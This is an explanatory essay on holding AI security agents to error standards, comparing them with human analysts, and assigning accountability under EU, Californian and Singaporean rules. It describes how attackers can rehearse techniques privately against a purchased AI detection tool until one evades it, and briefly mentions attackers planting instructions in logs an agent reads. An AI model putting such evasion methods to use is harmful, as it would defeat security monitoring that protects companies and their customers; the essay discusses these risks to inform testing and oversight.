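Some people argue that a tool should do at least as well as the people it helps or replaces. Kalra and Groves (2017) of the RAND Corporation made the best-known version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good*, which is about driverless cars. They estimated that allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver would, in most scenarios, save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In security, Sasha Slankamenac comes close to this view. He is willing to accept mistakes in 1–2% of an agent's actions, although he doesn't compare that figure with a human error rate.

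The argument is strong in a SOC because so many alerts are never investigated. In the Ponemon study, the average team investigated 37% of its alerts. Suppose a team chooses well, so that those 37% include 80% of the real attacks, and its analysts recognise 95% of the attacks they investigate. The team then catches 76% of all attacks. A tool that investigates every alert and misses 10% of attacks would catch 90%. The tool misses attacks it investigates twice as often as the analysts do, but the company is still safer with it. A fair comparison therefore also counts the attacks the team misses because it never investigates the alerts.

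There is no dependable figure for how many attacks human analysts miss in live work, because a SOC seldom learns about an attack that was dismissed, whether by an analyst or a tool. The 95% above is an assumption. Some indirect evidence comes from the security company Mandiant, which found in *M-Trends 2025* that 57% of the victims in its 2024 investigations first heard of the intrusion from an outsider, sometimes the attacker. But many of those intrusions may never have raised an alert, so this figure combines analysts' mistakes with gaps in the detection rules.

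A SOC can compare its analysts with an AI tool by giving both the same planted attacks, mixed in with ordinary alerts. The closer their miss rates, the more attacks the test needs. If the analysts miss 20% and the tool misses 5%, about 70 attacks each would give the SOC an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they miss 5% and 3%, it would need about 1,500 each. Most companies could run the first test but not the second. A company with a weak or overloaded team can therefore find out fairly quickly that a tool would help. A company with a good team may never know which is better, but it has less to gain from the tool and can wait.

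### One technique tried 20 times

Those who want a stricter standard for AI argue that an average miss rate hides how the misses are distributed. Suppose an attacker tries one technique 20 times, and each attempt reaches a different analyst. If each analyst misses it 5% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 miss it is

0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶,

which is zero for practical purposes. Now suppose an AI tool has a blind spot for 3% of techniques, and a technique that fools it once fools it every time. The probability that it misses all 20 attempts is 3%. The tool has a lower average miss rate than the analysts, but it is far more likely to let a whole campaign through unnoticed.

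Whether this is worse for the company depends on what happens after the first catch. The analysts have a 64% chance of missing at least one of the 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰), compared with 3% for the tool. If a single success ruins the company before anyone can react, the tool is much safer. But if the attempts are spread over several weeks, the SOC should respond to the first catch by searching for the other attempts and blocking the technique. On average, about 0.05 attempts would get past the analysts before that catch. The average for the tool is 0.6, because in the 3% of cases where it can't detect the technique, all 20 attempts get through.

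Real analysts' mistakes are not independent either, because they attend the same training, follow the same playbook and dismiss the same noisy rule. Suppose 1% of techniques fool every analyst, the analysts' other misses are random, and their average miss rate is still 5%. The chance that all 20 miss then rises from almost nothing to 1%. The tool's advantage in consistency may also be smaller than it looks, since language models can respond differently to identical prompts. If the tool misses a technique in its blind spot 90% of the time instead of always, and its average miss rate stays at 3%, the chance of missing all 20 falls to about 0.4%, which is lower than the analysts' 1%.

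A SOC should measure the repeat rate because the result depends heavily on it. When a tool misses a planted attack, a tester can run the same attack 20 more times and count the misses. This takes little effort and shows whether the tool misses that attack occasionally or consistently. The SOC should also count how many different techniques the attacks use. If a tool catches 300 planted attacks in a row, the upper bound on its miss rate for attacks of that kind is about 1%. But if those 300 attacks use only ten techniques, the upper bound on the share of techniques that could evade it is about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

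Attackers make matters worse because they don't choose techniques at random. An attacker who can buy or imitate the tool can test techniques against it in private until one works. If 3% of techniques fool the tool, the attacker has an even chance of finding one within 23 tries. After that, the attacker will use only the technique that works, so the 3% is irrelevant. The same technique may also work against every other customer of the same vendor. Attackers can't rehearse against a company's analysts without risking that one of them notices.

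### The case for a stricter standard

The six agencies in effect hold AI agents to a stricter standard than staff, since their limits on tasks and approvals apply regardless of the agent's record. EU legislators went further for AI that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the official text of the EU's AI Act, forbids companies and public bodies using such AI to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration and border control. Security guards don't need two confirmations when they recognise someone, but they also don't compare thousands of faces an hour.

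Repeated errors and manipulation are good reasons for a stricter standard for AI, but until a tool meets that standard, some of the alerts it could have investigated go unread. The harm is greatest for a team like the one that catches only 76% of attacks, and it would be unreasonable for that team to reject a tool that catches 90% for being imperfect.

Standards for AI should be strict where a repeated mistake would go unnoticed or do serious damage. A tool that sorts the queue and gives advice only needs to improve on current results, since analysts can still open any alert. If it closes alerts that no analyst has seen, the SOC should also test it against each attack technique and keep sampling the alerts it closes. An AI agent should need human approval to shut down a server, even if its average performance is excellent. This isn't a double standard if analysts also need a colleague's agreement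 before wiping a server.

### Why some say the comparison is the wrong one

Gupta and Mittal ended their talk with the advice to "make humans own the decision". They object less to AI's error rate than to the idea that a tool could be responsible for anything. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) take a similar legal position in *Of, for, and by the people*, arguing against legal personhood for AI systems partly because people could use such "persons" to escape their own liability.

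Holding someone responsible gives them a reason to take care. An analyst may lose her job over a careless decision, and a company may have to compensate its customers. An AI tool has no job, money or reputation to lose. Revoking its credentials prevents further damage but doesn't compensate anyone already harmed. If a company could blame its tool, it would have less reason to test the tool properly.

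This is convincing, but it doesn't settle how good a tool has to be. Even if a company accepts full responsibility for a bad tool, its customers would rather have avoided the damage than receive compensation. Human ownership can also be a formality. Banstola and colleagues note that at the university SOC, the analyst who closes a ticket answers for it even if the AI supplied wrong information. That is fair as long as the analyst can check the information, which the screenshots made easy there. It would be much less fair with a tool that shows only a verdict.

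A company can therefore accept this position and still need an error standard. It should compare the tool with its current team when deciding whether to use it, require better performance before granting it dangerous permissions, and hold people responsible for its mistakes in every case.

### How people judge human and machine mistakes

Companies may not apply any standard consistently, because people react differently to mistakes by machines than to mistakes by people. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with money at stake. Participants who had watched the model perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

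A SOC manager might withdraw a good tool after one embarrassing miss and return the work to analysts who miss more. This reaction is partly rational, because one miss by a tool may reveal a blind spot that affects every similar alert, while one analyst's slip reveals little about her colleagues. Running the missed attack again would show whether the manager should be worried. It also helps to write the rules for demoting the tool before it goes live, so that the manager doesn't have to invent a standard right after a miss.

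People can also be too lenient towards machines. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described to participants crashes in which a person and an automated car shared control. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the car less than the human driver. Similarly, when an approved AI action goes wrong, usually both the AI's proposal and the analyst's approval were mistakes. If managers react as the participants did, they will concentrate on the analyst and leave the faulty tool in place. The experiments used hypothetical car crashes, so the results may not carry over fully to a workplace where managers know the analyst and can check the logs.

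### Who should answer for what

The joint guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. It doesn't specify who should be responsible for what. A reasonable rule is to hold people responsible for errors they could have prevented.

Take the payment server again. At 2:15 on a Sunday morning the agent proposes a shutdown, the owner's deputy approves it, and the "attack" turns out to be a new backup job. The company loses $500,000 in sales. Investigators might find any of the following:

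- The vendor had replaced the model on Friday without telling its customers, and the new version confuses backups with data theft.
- The accountable owner knew that analysts had been overruling the agent more often for a month, but had not moved it back to giving advice.
- The deputy approved the shutdown without opening the evidence, which included the name of the backup program.
- The board had refused to pay for a second person on call, so the deputy was handling three urgent requests at once.

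Several of these failures may occur together, and one doesn't excuse the others. If the vendor secretly changed the model and the deputy ignored clear evidence, either of them could have prevented the loss.

The vendor should answer for faults in the product and for changes it didn't announce, but it may not pay for all the damage, because software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability. New EU rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable without proof of negligence. These rules protect individuals, however, so a company can't use them to recover lost sales. The company has to negotiate its own terms, including notice of model changes, access to records after an incident, and a liability cap that reflects the damage the agent could do.

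The accountable owner answers for the agent's permissions, its tests and the decision to promote or demote it. This makes sense only if the owner can withdraw a permission or demote the agent without asking the head of sales.

Approvers answer for the cases they approve, within the limits of the information and time they had. The board answers for the staffing, budget and risk appetite that set those limits. In the EU, the board's responsibility is partly a legal duty. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires the management of companies in the sectors it covers to approve security measures and oversee their implementation, and national law must make it possible to hold managers liable for violations. Directors should know which actions the company's agents can take without human approval, though they don't have to understand how a language model works.

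### When the approver takes the blame

The main danger in this arrangement is that a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes such cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

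One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who misjudged the state of the reactor. But an indicator light had misled them. It showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open. An analyst who sees "no suspicious activity found" after a search that failed is in a similar position.

An approver can be under time pressure without being in a moral crumple zone. The deputy in the payment server case has ten minutes, the original log entries and the right to refuse or choose a smaller step, such as blocking one address. If she has only that case to deal with and approves the shutdown without opening the evidence, it is fair to hold her responsible.

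Elish's description would, however, fit an analyst well if he had to get through all 76 daily reviews in the simulated SOC, at about six minutes each, saw only the agent's summaries, and had a manager who complained whenever the queue grew. He could refuse a request in theory, but he couldn't investigate enough of them to know which to refuse. If he approved a wrong account lock, the log would show his name beside it, but the decision to give him 76 reviews might not be recorded anywhere.

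Between these two cases, the company can hold approvers responsible for what was in the file and the owner for what was missing from it. The deputy should have noticed the backup program if the evidence named it, but she had no way to know about it if the agent never looked up the backup schedule. After a serious mistake, investigators can run what aviation safety specialists call a substitution test. They give the same request to five colleagues who don't know how it turned out, with the same information and the same ten minutes. If four of them approve it too, punishing the deputy won't prevent the next mistake. The test works best when the colleagues also have their normal workload to handle, since rested people in a quiet room would make the original decision look worse than it was.

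### What the EU's AI Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act contains a useful list of what an approver needs. Articles 14 and 26 apply to AI systems the law classifies as high-risk. Article 14 covers what the provider, usually the vendor, must build, and Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation using the system.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as amended to July 2026, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. For a security agent, a safe state should include a list of the actions the agent has already taken.

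Article 14 also names automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness doesn't give the analyst with 76 reviews any more time. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the version published before the July amendments took effect, is more helpful because it requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That support arguably includes enough time to read the evidence, although the article doesn't mention workload.

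Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion 29 days after its security team recorded it. That delay would be hard to reconcile with such a rule, though the case happened outside the EU.

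These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk are also late. They were due in February, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, and in September the Commission's website still described them as a draft.

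### Whether a security tool counts as high-risk

Most tools that triage alerts probably do not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text excludes components meant only for cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). For example, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, an AI system that monitors an electricity company's networks for intruders and alerts security staff is not high-risk, because it serves only cybersecurity and operates independently of the systems that control the grid.

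An agent that can disconnect one of those control systems doesn't match that example. It may still be exempt, since the exclusion depends on the tool's purpose, but its mistakes could cause a power cut. It is also less clear whether a tool with two purposes is exempt. The Commission treats AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but it lists another anomaly detector as outside the rules because a human operator checks its findings. These examples are so similar that an energy company should get legal advice before it uses one tool to detect both intruders and grid faults. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that a system outside this category can still be high-risk by another route.

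For an ordinary company, that route is more likely to be employment. Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about their terms of work, promotion or dismissal. A security agent reads a lot about employees, such as when they usually start work and which files they open.

The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a courier company's AI that tracks parcels and alerts an employee when one takes the wrong route. The Commission considers this outside the rules because the system supports the workflow and monitors workers only incidentally. The page has no example of security monitoring, but by the same reasoning, a tool that looks for stolen accounts should also be outside the rules, as long as nobody uses it to judge the account holders.

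A tool that looks for dishonest employees is much more likely to count as high-risk under the Act. Some products give each employee a risk score based on, for example, late-night logins and large downloads. If the score is meant to evaluate employees' behaviour, the tool probably falls under Annex III. The Act exempts some low-impact systems in the listed areas, but not those that profile people. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) counts monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scoring among the systems for which the profiling rule matters most.

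An AI tool may count as high-risk even if a manager signs off on its decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a system as intended to make decisions about workers even when a person formally takes the decision, if that person relies significantly on the system's output. If the manufacturer's personnel department uses a tool to decide whom to dismiss for suspicious downloads, the tool is covered even though a manager signs every letter. Like Elish, the draft focuses on who really shapes a decision, but it does so to classify systems, not to assign blame.

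A system can also become high-risk when a company changes how it uses it. Suppose the manufacturer buys a triage agent to find intruders, and a year later managers ask for its login records to see who starts work late. That is a new purpose, and under Article 25 a company that gives a system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. The accountable owner should therefore treat such a request like one for a new permission. Other laws apply whether or not the system is high-risk. German law, for instance, gives the works council a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor employees.

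A SOC whose tools are exempt could still adopt the main parts of Articles 14 and 26. A careful company would do most of this anyway, and would then have less to change if its tool later becomes high-risk.

### California and Singapore

California has made part of the accountability argument into law. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when someone sues a person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a company's AI security agent wrongly blocks a Californian supplier and the supplier sues, the company can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own.

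AB 316 removes one excuse but doesn't make companies liable for everything their AI does. The supplier still has to prove its case, and the company can argue that the block didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault, such as a vendor that changed the model without notice or an attacker who planted instructions in a log. The law leaves the courts to divide blame between vendor and customer, and good records of versions and approvals will matter a great deal in such a dispute.

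Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

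It gives more practical advice on automation bias than the AI Act does. Organisations should train the people who oversee agents and regularly audit whether the oversight still works. A SOC that plants wrong recommendations in its approval queue to test reviewers would already have figures to show an auditor.
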